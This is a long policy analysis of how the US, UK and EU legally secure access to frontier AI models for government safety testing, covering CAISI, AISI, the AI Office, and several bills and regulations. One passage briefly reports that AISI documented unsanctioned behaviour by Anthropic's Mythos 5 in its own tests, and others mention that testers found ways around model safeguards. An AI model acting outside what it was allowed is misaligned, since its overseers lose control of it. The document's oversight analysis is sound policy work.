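In return, the order promises companies "appropriate" protection for their secrets, though they cannot enforce that promise in court. Another risk, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that gathering sensitive details of many companies' models on federal systems would make those systems a target.

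Under the final clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot cite it as authority to make a developer wait for permission to release one. The clause applies only to section 3, however, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The clause therefore does not guarantee that the government will never restrict a model, and a later president could revoke it along with the rest of the order.

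### Why the order creates no duty for companies

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can impose duties on private companies only by using a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. President Biden's 2023 order on AI invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make some developers report safety test results. Order 14409 cites the president's authority in general terms and names no statute that would let him demand a model.

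Section 3 describes what officials "shall" do and what developers "would be able to" do. It sets no deadline for companies and no penalty for not taking part. The order also gives agencies no new money or wider legal powers, since they must carry it out within existing law and subject to appropriations. An agency that receives a model under the framework therefore needs its own legal basis for accepting it, as NIST does.

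The Congressional Research Service listed three gaps in the voluntary design: major developers may decline to join, officials may define the covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model.

### Pressure without a duty

Ropes & Gray argues that voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard of care once most of an industry has joined. A developer that stays out may then face informal pressure and damage to its reputation, even if it has no legal duty to join. The firm compares this to California's certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state, which could set expectations well beyond state purchasing. Davis Wright Tremaine raises the possibility that officials will use the review period to impose "soft mandates", or to win concessions from a developer that is anxious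 to launch.

Events in June 2026 gave companies reason to take that possibility seriously. The administration's use of export controls, which restrict what may be supplied to foreigners, forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) adds that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Whether or not the controls were lawful, they had stopped a developer from offering a product, which gives later government requests for early access more weight.

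This pressure has weaknesses as a substitute for law. It works best on companies that sell to the government or fear its export powers, and less well on foreign ones. Ropes & Gray expects some non-American developers to hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency, partly because their own governments may object. The pressure also depends on which officials are paying attention. Five Democratic senators complained about this in August 2026. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, called the administration's handling of new models unpredictable and its standards for judging their risk opaque. A statute would at least set out what a company had to do and give it something to challenge in court.

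CAISI had little part in the June decisions. Transformer reported that CAISI's staff appear to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and that the center's head received a briefing on the model's abilities. The outcome nonetheless depended on a contest among officials and business leaders close to the president. CAISI's agreements gave it access to models, but no one in government or at the companies had to act on what it found.

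### A bill to write CAISI into law

The most modest proposal would write CAISI's existing work into law. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. The center would have to create a process for voluntary agreements to evaluate advanced systems for risks to national and economic security, in both classified and unclassified settings. Both developers and organisations that can evaluate such systems could sign these agreements, which would give private testers a recognised way to take part in the government's work. The center would publish its definition of a "covered frontier system" within 180 days, whereas the executive order relies on a classified benchmark.

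The bill gives the center no power to regulate, make rules or enforce anything. The center could publish a company's confidential information only with the company's consent, and no federal, state or local body could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Section 272 now restricts regulatory use in this way only for NIST's cybersecurity standards work. The bill would extend the restriction to everything a developer shares with the center.

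The center's funding caused more debate than its powers. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the center's 2026 appropriation. In committee, Obernolte himself called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know the right figure. He did the same with an amendment to lift the limit of 15 on how many specialists the center could hire outside the normal federal rules on appointments and pay. Transformer reported that House budget rules were also an obstacle to authorising more than $20 million.

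The bill has advanced further than the other proposals. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics's legislation tracker (*AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026), and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. But as of mid-September, none of the bills the committee had approved, including this one, had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte hoped to combine them into a single bill for a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

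### The Great American AI Act and licensed auditors

Compulsory outside scrutiny entered the House debate with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. It would have written CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years, and moved it from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department. CAISI would also have licensed "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would audit the largest developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain a licensed auditor.

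Lau and colleagues describe audits twice a year, compulsory reports of critical incidents and penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the penalty as $1 million per violation and reports that industry objects to the auditing and data-sharing requirements. A developer would have to use a private auditor but, according to Transformer, would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. CAISI's own access to models would still depend on what developers agreed to.

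The draft's most contested provision would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. It would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Transformer, the provision left the draft with almost no chance in the current Congress because most Democrats found it too broad. The package was then split up. The Science Committee took the parts on research and CAISI, and the safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

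The FRONTIER Act goes further than the executive order. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security with the power to license outside assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. The commentary also interprets the bill as requiring a report within 72 hours when a developer loses control of a model, even if no harm results.

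As of mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. But Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House was also about to leave for its pre-election break.

### Mandatory reviews in the Senate

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has tried to give the government itself a right to examine models. His first proposal, the Secure AI Act of July 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model at least 21 days before offering it commercially. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Developers would have to supply the model's weights and the software and settings needed to run it, so the agency could test the model without relying on the company's computers. A company that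 refused would get a warning and seven days to comply, then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

The duty would cover only giving access. Developers would not need the NSA's approval for a release, and the agency would offer guidance but could not make them fix what it found. A developer could launch on the 22nd day even if the testers had not finished. King & Spalding, a law firm, notes that the bill does not set out a procedure for disputes over test results or explain how companies would take part in a classified review. These omissions matter because a company could not readily contest a finding it was not allowed to see.

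Even so, Warner's bill shows that Congress could require testing without creating a licensing system. The executive order's clause against mandatory licensing would not prevent this, because an executive order cannot limit what Congress enacts. The Congressional Research Service mentions another bill, the House's Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

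On 29 September Warner tried to pass a mandatory-review bill with different terms, but a Republican objection blocked it. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported that the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and the tax service. The Senate often passes bills without a recorded vote if no senator objects, so a single objection is poor evidence of how a majority would vote. The prospects for a compromise were weak, though. On the day of the objection, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

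### Whether to codify the center

One argument for codifying CAISI is that the executive branch has disrupted it so easily. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer linked the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The center has also stopped publishing its reports, and the government has asked its staff to answer informally to a White House office, according to a November Associated Press story on ABC News.

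The fear is that political staff could soften a finding that embarrassed a favoured company, or sharpen one about a company out of favour. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the news agency that she hoped nonpartisan experts would fill such a role. Transformer argues that a center established by Congress would be harder to abolish and better able to recruit. The AI Security and Innovation Act would also give the center's director a place in any White House process on AI policy, which the center lacked when officials decided what to do about Anthropic's models.

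The argument for relying on NIST's broad powers is that they have let the center add classified testing, new partners and evaluations of foreign models without waiting for Congress. A statute would write into law details that may soon look wrong, and Obernolte's withdrawn amendments show that even he, the bill's sponsor, is unsure of the right budget and staff. Some of those details could also make the center less useful. The bill's rule requiring consent to publish what companies share would be much harder to change than a term in an agreement, which the parties can renegotiate.

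People who favour the closer tie to the White House also have a reasonable argument, because a direct line could get the center's findings read. In June the center had technical knowledge but little influence, and officials nearer the president made the decisions. The problem is that the tie is informal. Congress can question a formal reporting line and the public can see that it exists, but neither is true of a private request to staff. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center.

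Codifying the center as the bill proposes would not remove this worry. The commerce secretary, whom the president appoints, would choose the center's director. The bill gives the director neither a fixed term nor protection against dismissal, so what happened to Burns could happen again. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, although the bill would also require a yearly report to two congressional committees. The center would cease to exist five years after the law took effect unless Congress renewed it.

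On balance the case for codifying the center is stronger, mainly because the risks of leaving it as it is have already materialised, while Congress could amend the particular clauses that cause most of the drawbacks. The bill could keep the center's power to negotiate its own agreements, drop the cap on specialist staff and give the director a fixed term. A fixed term would do more for the independence of the center's findings than anything now in the bill.

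## The legal basis in the United Kingdom, and what happened when models were withheld

Sections of the U.S. Code let NIST study AI systems and sign agreements with companies, but AISI has no statute of its own. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer in the House of Lords, described it in June 2026 as "a unit within DSIT", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary debates. Its staff are civil servants, who can receive models and promise to keep companies' secrets because ministers can.

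### How ministers act without a statute

Many British public bodies can do only what an act of Parliament allows. Because Parliament created Ofcom, the communications regulator, Ofcom needs a power in an act before it can take on new work. Ministers have more freedom because they act for the Crown, which the law treats as a person. Like any other person, the Crown can make contracts, employ staff and ask a company for voluntary help without a statute that permits it.

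Lawyers call these the Crown's common-law powers, because they come from judges' decisions, not legislation. Officials long called the idea the "Ram doctrine", after Sir Granville Ram, the government's chief legislative drafter, who advised in 1945 that a minister could do anything the Crown could do unless a statute prevented it. The House of Lords Constitution Committee concluded in 2013 that the phrase was inaccurate and should no longer be used, since the courts restrict ministers in other ways too.

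The Court of Appeal applied this kind of reasoning in 2000, when it allowed the Department of Health to keep a list of people it considered unsuitable for work with children. No statute provided for the list, but a private body could have kept one. Testing an AI model is an easier case, because the company that owns the model has agreed to the test and nobody loses their livelihood because of the result.

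That agreement is essential because a minister who has only a private citizen's powers can't make Anthropic hand over a model. Officials have needed clear legal authority to interfere with anyone's property since *Entick v Carrington* (1765), in which the court ruled that the king's messengers had no right to search a writer's house and take his papers.

The government's inherent powers are also limited where Parliament has already legislated. During the First World War the government took over a London hotel and claimed that these powers freed it from paying the compensation that legislation required. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected the claim in 1920. If Parliament passed a law setting a procedure for AI testing, ministers would therefore find it hard to avoid that procedure by going back to informal agreements.

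Judges disagree about whether ministers may use these powers only for recognisably governmental purposes. Lord Justice Carnwath proposed that limit in a 2008 case on the reorganisation of local councils, but another judge on the same court thought it unnecessary. The Supreme Court noted in 2013 that the extent of the powers was still controversial. AISI would satisfy the limit if it applied, since testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is plainly a governmental purpose.

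The same freedom lets ministers change AISI whenever they like. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute in a speech in Munich and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. He could do this without a vote in Parliament. Tarassenko warned that a future government could repurpose the institute or close it overnight. He had drafted a bill to make it an independent statutory body that would test models before and after release and advise Parliament as well as ministers, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that allocates debating time to members' bills.

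By October 2026 DSIT no longer existed and the culture department had taken over its cyber security bill, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. AISI carried on, but the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still in DSIT's name. Because they are not binding, their value depends on whether the ministers who inherited them want to continue them.

### The Treasury's rule on continuing spending

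Parliament approves departments' spending every year through Supply and Appropriation Acts, and that approval is enough to make the spending lawful. But the Treasury agreed with the Commons Public Accounts Committee in 1932 that a department's continuing functions should normally also rest on specific legislation, and it has kept the rule in *Managing Public Money*, its handbook for departments. The handbook makes exceptions for routine business, such as employing staff and buying supplies, and for schemes that last up to two years or cost less than about £2 million a year.

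AISI is too old, at three years, and far too expensive to use the exceptions for temporary and cheap schemes. The government could argue that advising ministers about a new technology is routine business. A better argument is that AISI does research, since the Science and Technology Act 1965 lets ministers carry out and pay for scientific research. Ministers describe AISI in those terms. In April 2026, for example, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute's role was to build an evidence base about the risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page on a site that republishes parliamentary records.

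Ministers have not mentioned the Treasury rule in any of their answers about AISI's powers, so it is unclear which of these arguments, if either, the government relies on. The research argument fits joint work on safeguards well, but it fits routine checks before every launch less well. The American law on cooperative research also fits such checks less well.

Breaking the rule would not make AISI's tests unlawful, because the rule is an understanding between the Treasury and Parliament. The Public Accounts Committee would probably ask hard questions of the official accountable for the department's money.

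### The bill that did not arrive

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In its first King's Speech, the annual statement of the laws it plans to pass, the new Labour government committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In January 2025 ministers agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on it shortly, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The campaign group ControlAI says the government had also promised to make AISI a statutory body.

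The bill would have required companies to give their models to AISI for testing. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that ministers kept postponing it because they feared a backlash from the new Trump administration. After that, ministers stopped giving direct answers to questions about AISI's powers. Asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied on 18 July 2025 that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), did not mention the institute.

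On 28 October, when asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that AISI was committed to scientific research and that existing regulators should oversee most AI (Parallel Parliament). The same day, when asked about making tests before release compulsory, Narayan said that AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

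The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Asked in the Lords three weeks later to explain the change of course, the minister said that AI had many uses and that each sector's regulator understood its own risks best. That argument is reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's lending model, but much weaker for a model that is unusually good at hacking. Such a model is dangerous before any bank or hospital buys it, and no sector regulator is responsible for the company that built it. Several peers made this objection in the same debate.

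Ministers have since left open the possibility of legislation. "We will legislate where we need to," the minister told the Lords on 16 July (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

Some members of the Lords have proposed giving AISI a role in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and transport. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of proposed amendments, includes one from Tarassenko that would make certain digital firms follow AISI's guidance when they rely on AI products. Baroness Harding of Winscombe proposed letting AISI ask for interim reports after a cyber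 incident. Neither amendment would require a developer to hand over a model.

### The testing that did need a law

Ministers asked Parliament to change the law because the criminal law was an obstacle to testing whether AI models would produce child sexual abuse images. Creating or possessing such images is a crime, even if an AI system made them and even if the person who prompted it was checking its safeguards. A company that tested its image generator in good faith therefore risked prosecution if the generator produced them.

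In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. Under the scheme described in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the technology and home secretaries would designate authorised testers, including AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds child abuse images online and has them taken down. The testers could also check for protections against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. A group of experts would design rules to protect the data and the people doing the testing.

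AISI's ordinary work has needed only the Crown's common-law powers, because no law forbids a government employee from asking a chatbot about pathogens with the developer's consent. Those powers do not let ministers suspend the criminal law, which the Bill of Rights of 1689 bars them from doing without Parliament's consent.

As the department described it, the amendment would protect testers from prosecution, but the announcement does not mention any duty on a developer to let an outside charity examine its model.

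### June to October 2026

American export controls in June 2026 gave the first sign that Britain could lose access to American AI models. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use version of its powerful Mythos model, on 9 June. Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, quotes the order and links it to a dispute over a flaw that might let attackers past the safeguards. The US *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) criticises the Commerce Department for not disclosing the security concern behind the order.

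The order meant that Anthropic needed a licence to supply the models to any foreigner. According to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 1 July. The university was announcing a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who noted that lawyers considered this the first use of export controls against a live AI service.

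AISI had tested both models before they launched, so the order came too late to stop that work. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had early access. But the wording RUSI quotes makes no exception for allied governments. If Lutnick had given the same order a month earlier, it would have covered AISI's testers, except any who were American.

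Three weeks later MPs on the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked Narayan about AISI's dependence on American goodwill, in an exchange recorded in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, argued that AISI had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had too little time. Narayan disputed that and offered to send the committee details. He said Britain was the only country besides the United States with early access to the leading closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had won this access through "capability, not statute". He also called the access "very tenuous".

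On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, American bodies had tested it beforehand but AISI had not, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. British officials told the Financial Times that the exclusion looked like part of "a wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

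The best evidence about this episode is a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also wrote that AISI was in daily contact with developers and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. So Anthropic had not singled AISI out, and AISI had not lost early access to every American model. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that AISI had recently published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 in AISI's own tests. That may also have caused friction, but a rule excluding every organisation abroad would be enough to explain the refusal.

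MPs had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when Parliament would not be sitting. Select committees can press any public body, but an act could have required the institute to report to Parliament every year, as some regulators must.

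On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". ITPro asked both companies for confirmation but had received no reply by the time it published.

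The official's remark may not conflict with AISI's early work on GPT-6 Astra, since the American tests could have finished in time for British ones to follow. The request also resembles the voluntary first look in Executive Order 14409. But the evidence for a general hold comes only from anonymous sources, whereas AISI's director confirmed in writing that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. Ministers have never said publicly that AISI lost access more widely.

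In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported this as a resumption after the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the American government but did not describe any lasting guarantee. According to The Indian Express, he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

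### What a British statute could have changed

If Parliament had passed a law in 2025 requiring developers to give AISI each new model three weeks before offering it to British customers, with heavy fines for refusing, the law would have affected each of the 2026 episodes differently.

It would not have helped against Lutnick's order. Giving AISI the model would have meant giving foreign nationals access, so Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments. An American company in that position would almost certainly obey its own government and keep the model out of Britain, and it would then have no obligations to AISI there.

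The law would not have reached Mythos 5.1 either. If, as de Zoete wrote, no organisation outside the United States had the model, Anthropic had not offered it to British customers and the duty would not have applied. Parliament could write a broader duty covering any developer that does business in Britain, wherever it sells the model in question. Under such a duty, Anthropic would have had to send abroad a model that it was keeping inside the United States, and Britain could have punished a refusal only by penalising the company's other business.

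The law might have made a difference on 22 September. The White House had reportedly made a request, which has no legal force, and a company can turn down a request more easily if it has a legal duty to someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI could have told officials that they would not launch in Britain until AISI had its three weeks. The Americans could still have gone first. British customers would have had to wait for the new models, if they could otherwise have bought them on the day. But under the law the companies would have lost sales if AISI missed its test, whereas at present they can launch in Britain on time without it.

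No company would make that choice lightly, but Britain is a much smaller market than the United States. Narayan told MPs that none of the leading developers was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there. He said this narrowed the government's options, and he blamed 15 years of failure by the British state and technology sector. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, so the American government would still have power over it.

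A statute would have more effect within the UK. It could protect the institute from sudden closure, require it to report to Parliament and satisfy the Treasury's rule on continuing spending. It could also give a public body the power to act on a bad result, which AISI lacks. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a commentary addressed to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, Ritchie points out that the institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot make it do so. Narayan conceded to MPs that Britain could not stop a release, or capable Chinese models, since anyone can download some of them.

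Woodward and Rogoyski's Surrey white paper recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This deals more directly with what happened, because the June order and, reportedly, the September request came from the American government. But such guarantees might not be enough, since the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share access to models and that did not secure Mythos 5.1 for AISI. A stronger guarantee would have to bind the White House and the Commerce Department, which are less likely to accept limits than two testing institutes that do similar work.

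Researchers at the University of Oxford propose that Britain build advanced AI jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, so that it has a model of its own to test (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The day after they briefed MPs, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to technology. However, a jointly built model would take years, and AISI would still need permission to access the American ones.

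### Compulsory access or earned trust

On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group that studies data and AI, called for a dedicated British regulator. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the regulator could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute praised AISI's technical skill but argued that nothing connected its findings to anyone with the power to act on them. Even if every developer sent every model on time, a company could still launch a model in which AISI had found a serious danger.

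One peer gave the Lords a recent example on 16 June, saying that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch and that Anthropic had released them regardless. The peer did not say whether Anthropic had fixed the faults before release, which matters because the purpose of such tests is to find faults for the developer to fix. The minister did not dispute the account. She replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised businesses on how to protect themselves.

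Those who prefer voluntary access argue that trust produces deeper access than law could. The deep access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI in 2025 supports this argument. If a statute demanded "access", a reluctant company could supply just a working model and a short manual, and lawyers could argue for months over whether that was enough. The RUSI commentary notes that developers are wary of giving access to the EU's AI Office "because it is a regulator". This is a single remark without examples, but the reasoning is easy to follow, since a company that shows a regulator its weak points may be giving it evidence against itself.

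Narayan defended the current method on its results. He told MPs that Britain already had access that no other country outside the United States could match, so anyone who wanted to change the method would have to show that a new one would do better. One peer went further than Narayan in the June debate, arguing that Anthropic's decision to send Mythos to AISI proved that companies had commercial reasons to take safety seriously. In August, however, Narayan told Reuters that he would look at regulation to force testing before release if it became the right tool, ITPro reported.

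The events of the autumn weakened the case for relying on trust, though perhaps less than it seems. Nothing in de Zoete's letter suggests that Anthropic had stopped trusting AISI. If the reports are right, the company's own government intervened, and goodwill between a company and a foreign institute counts for little against that government's wishes. A British power to compel access would have met the same obstacle. But the episode weakens Narayan's argument from results, because the result he was defending in July had partly failed by September.

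The strongest answer to the worry about trust is to give the powers to a body other than AISI. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the successor to Byrne's committee, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, delay or prohibit a release and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access", and a material change to a system's safeguards would require a new assessment. The published memoranda contain no similar requirement for reassessment.

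Separating AISI from the regulator would not completely remove the problem, because a company would still have a reason to show AISI less if AISI's evidence could lead to a ban. Much would depend on whether AISI had to pass on everything it learned, or only findings above a level of danger that the company knew in advance. Separation is still better than making AISI the regulator, as ControlAI proposes, because most of the cooperative work on safeguards could continue as it does now. The regulator's power to demand a model would then matter mainly when a developer refused to cooperate.

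The government had not gone nearly that far by October. Narayan promised in his Imperial College speech to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government plans to amend the cyber security bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses are easier to identify and review. Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on British policy, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She noted that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and that the duty to report might fall on the operators of essential services who suffer an attack instead of the companies whose models carried it out.

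## The European Union's legal power to test models

European Union law goes further than American or British law by letting a public body, the AI Office, order a company to hand over a model for testing. The Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers have had to follow those rules since August 2025, and the Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. But it can demand a model only in certain situations, and generally not before release.

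The rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Every such company must document its models. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### From documents to a test

The Commission normally starts by requesting information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it may ask a developer for the documents that the Act already requires, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they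 send.

Testing comes under the next article. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two situations in which the Office may evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board of member states' representatives:

- The information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act.
- The Office wants to investigate systemic risks at European level, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

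Under the compliance ground, testing is a fallback, so the Office has little reason to use it when a developer answers every question fully. The risk ground is wider, because the words "in particular" leave room for the Office to act without an alert from the panel, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

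Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, but the developer cannot insist on one to gain time. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

### What the Office can ask for

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and the means to inspect and change its state during a conversation. This may include every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

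None of the published British memoranda goes nearly this far. The regulation forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", though it doesn't mention reduced-safeguard models. If a developer's staff already use a version without refusals, the Office could very probably demand it. It is less clear whether the Office could make a developer build one.

The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection to the model, which would help an evaluator that needs to repeat an attack dozens of times. It can also make the developer switch off logs of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

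### Outside experts and secrets

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure or directly from the scientific panel. When judging independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts aren't an automatic bar, but they could exclude some of the best-qualified testers, since private evaluators often earn their living by working for developers.

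A developer may submit reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. The Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect secrets.

Article 78 of the Act requires confidentiality, and the implementing regulation extends this duty to outside experts. They must protect the sensitive information they receive and keep it available to the Commission, which must check their security arrangements before appointing them. They must also obey Article 339 of the EU's main treaty, which binds officials to professional secrecy. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission may not disclose business secrets except as the rules allow. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, including other companies' secrets, but may not pass those secrets to their client.

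European law supplies this protection in advance, but the developer cannot make it a condition of access.

### The cost of refusing

A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission can impose the fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and, under the implementing regulation, allow at least 21 days for a response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

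According to its *Article 93* page, the European Commission may require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It may also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. AISI and CAISI have no such powers.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including stopping a model from "being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. The Act's definition of making a model available covers later supplies as well as the first, so this measure could stop the supply of a model already on the market. Using it to block a first launch would be harder to defend, because the Act largely excludes models still in testing.

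### What changed in the summer of 2026

Two new laws issued just before the powers took effect on 2 August left Articles 91, 92 and 101 unchanged. The implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August, added the procedural detail. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, mostly changed other parts of the Act.

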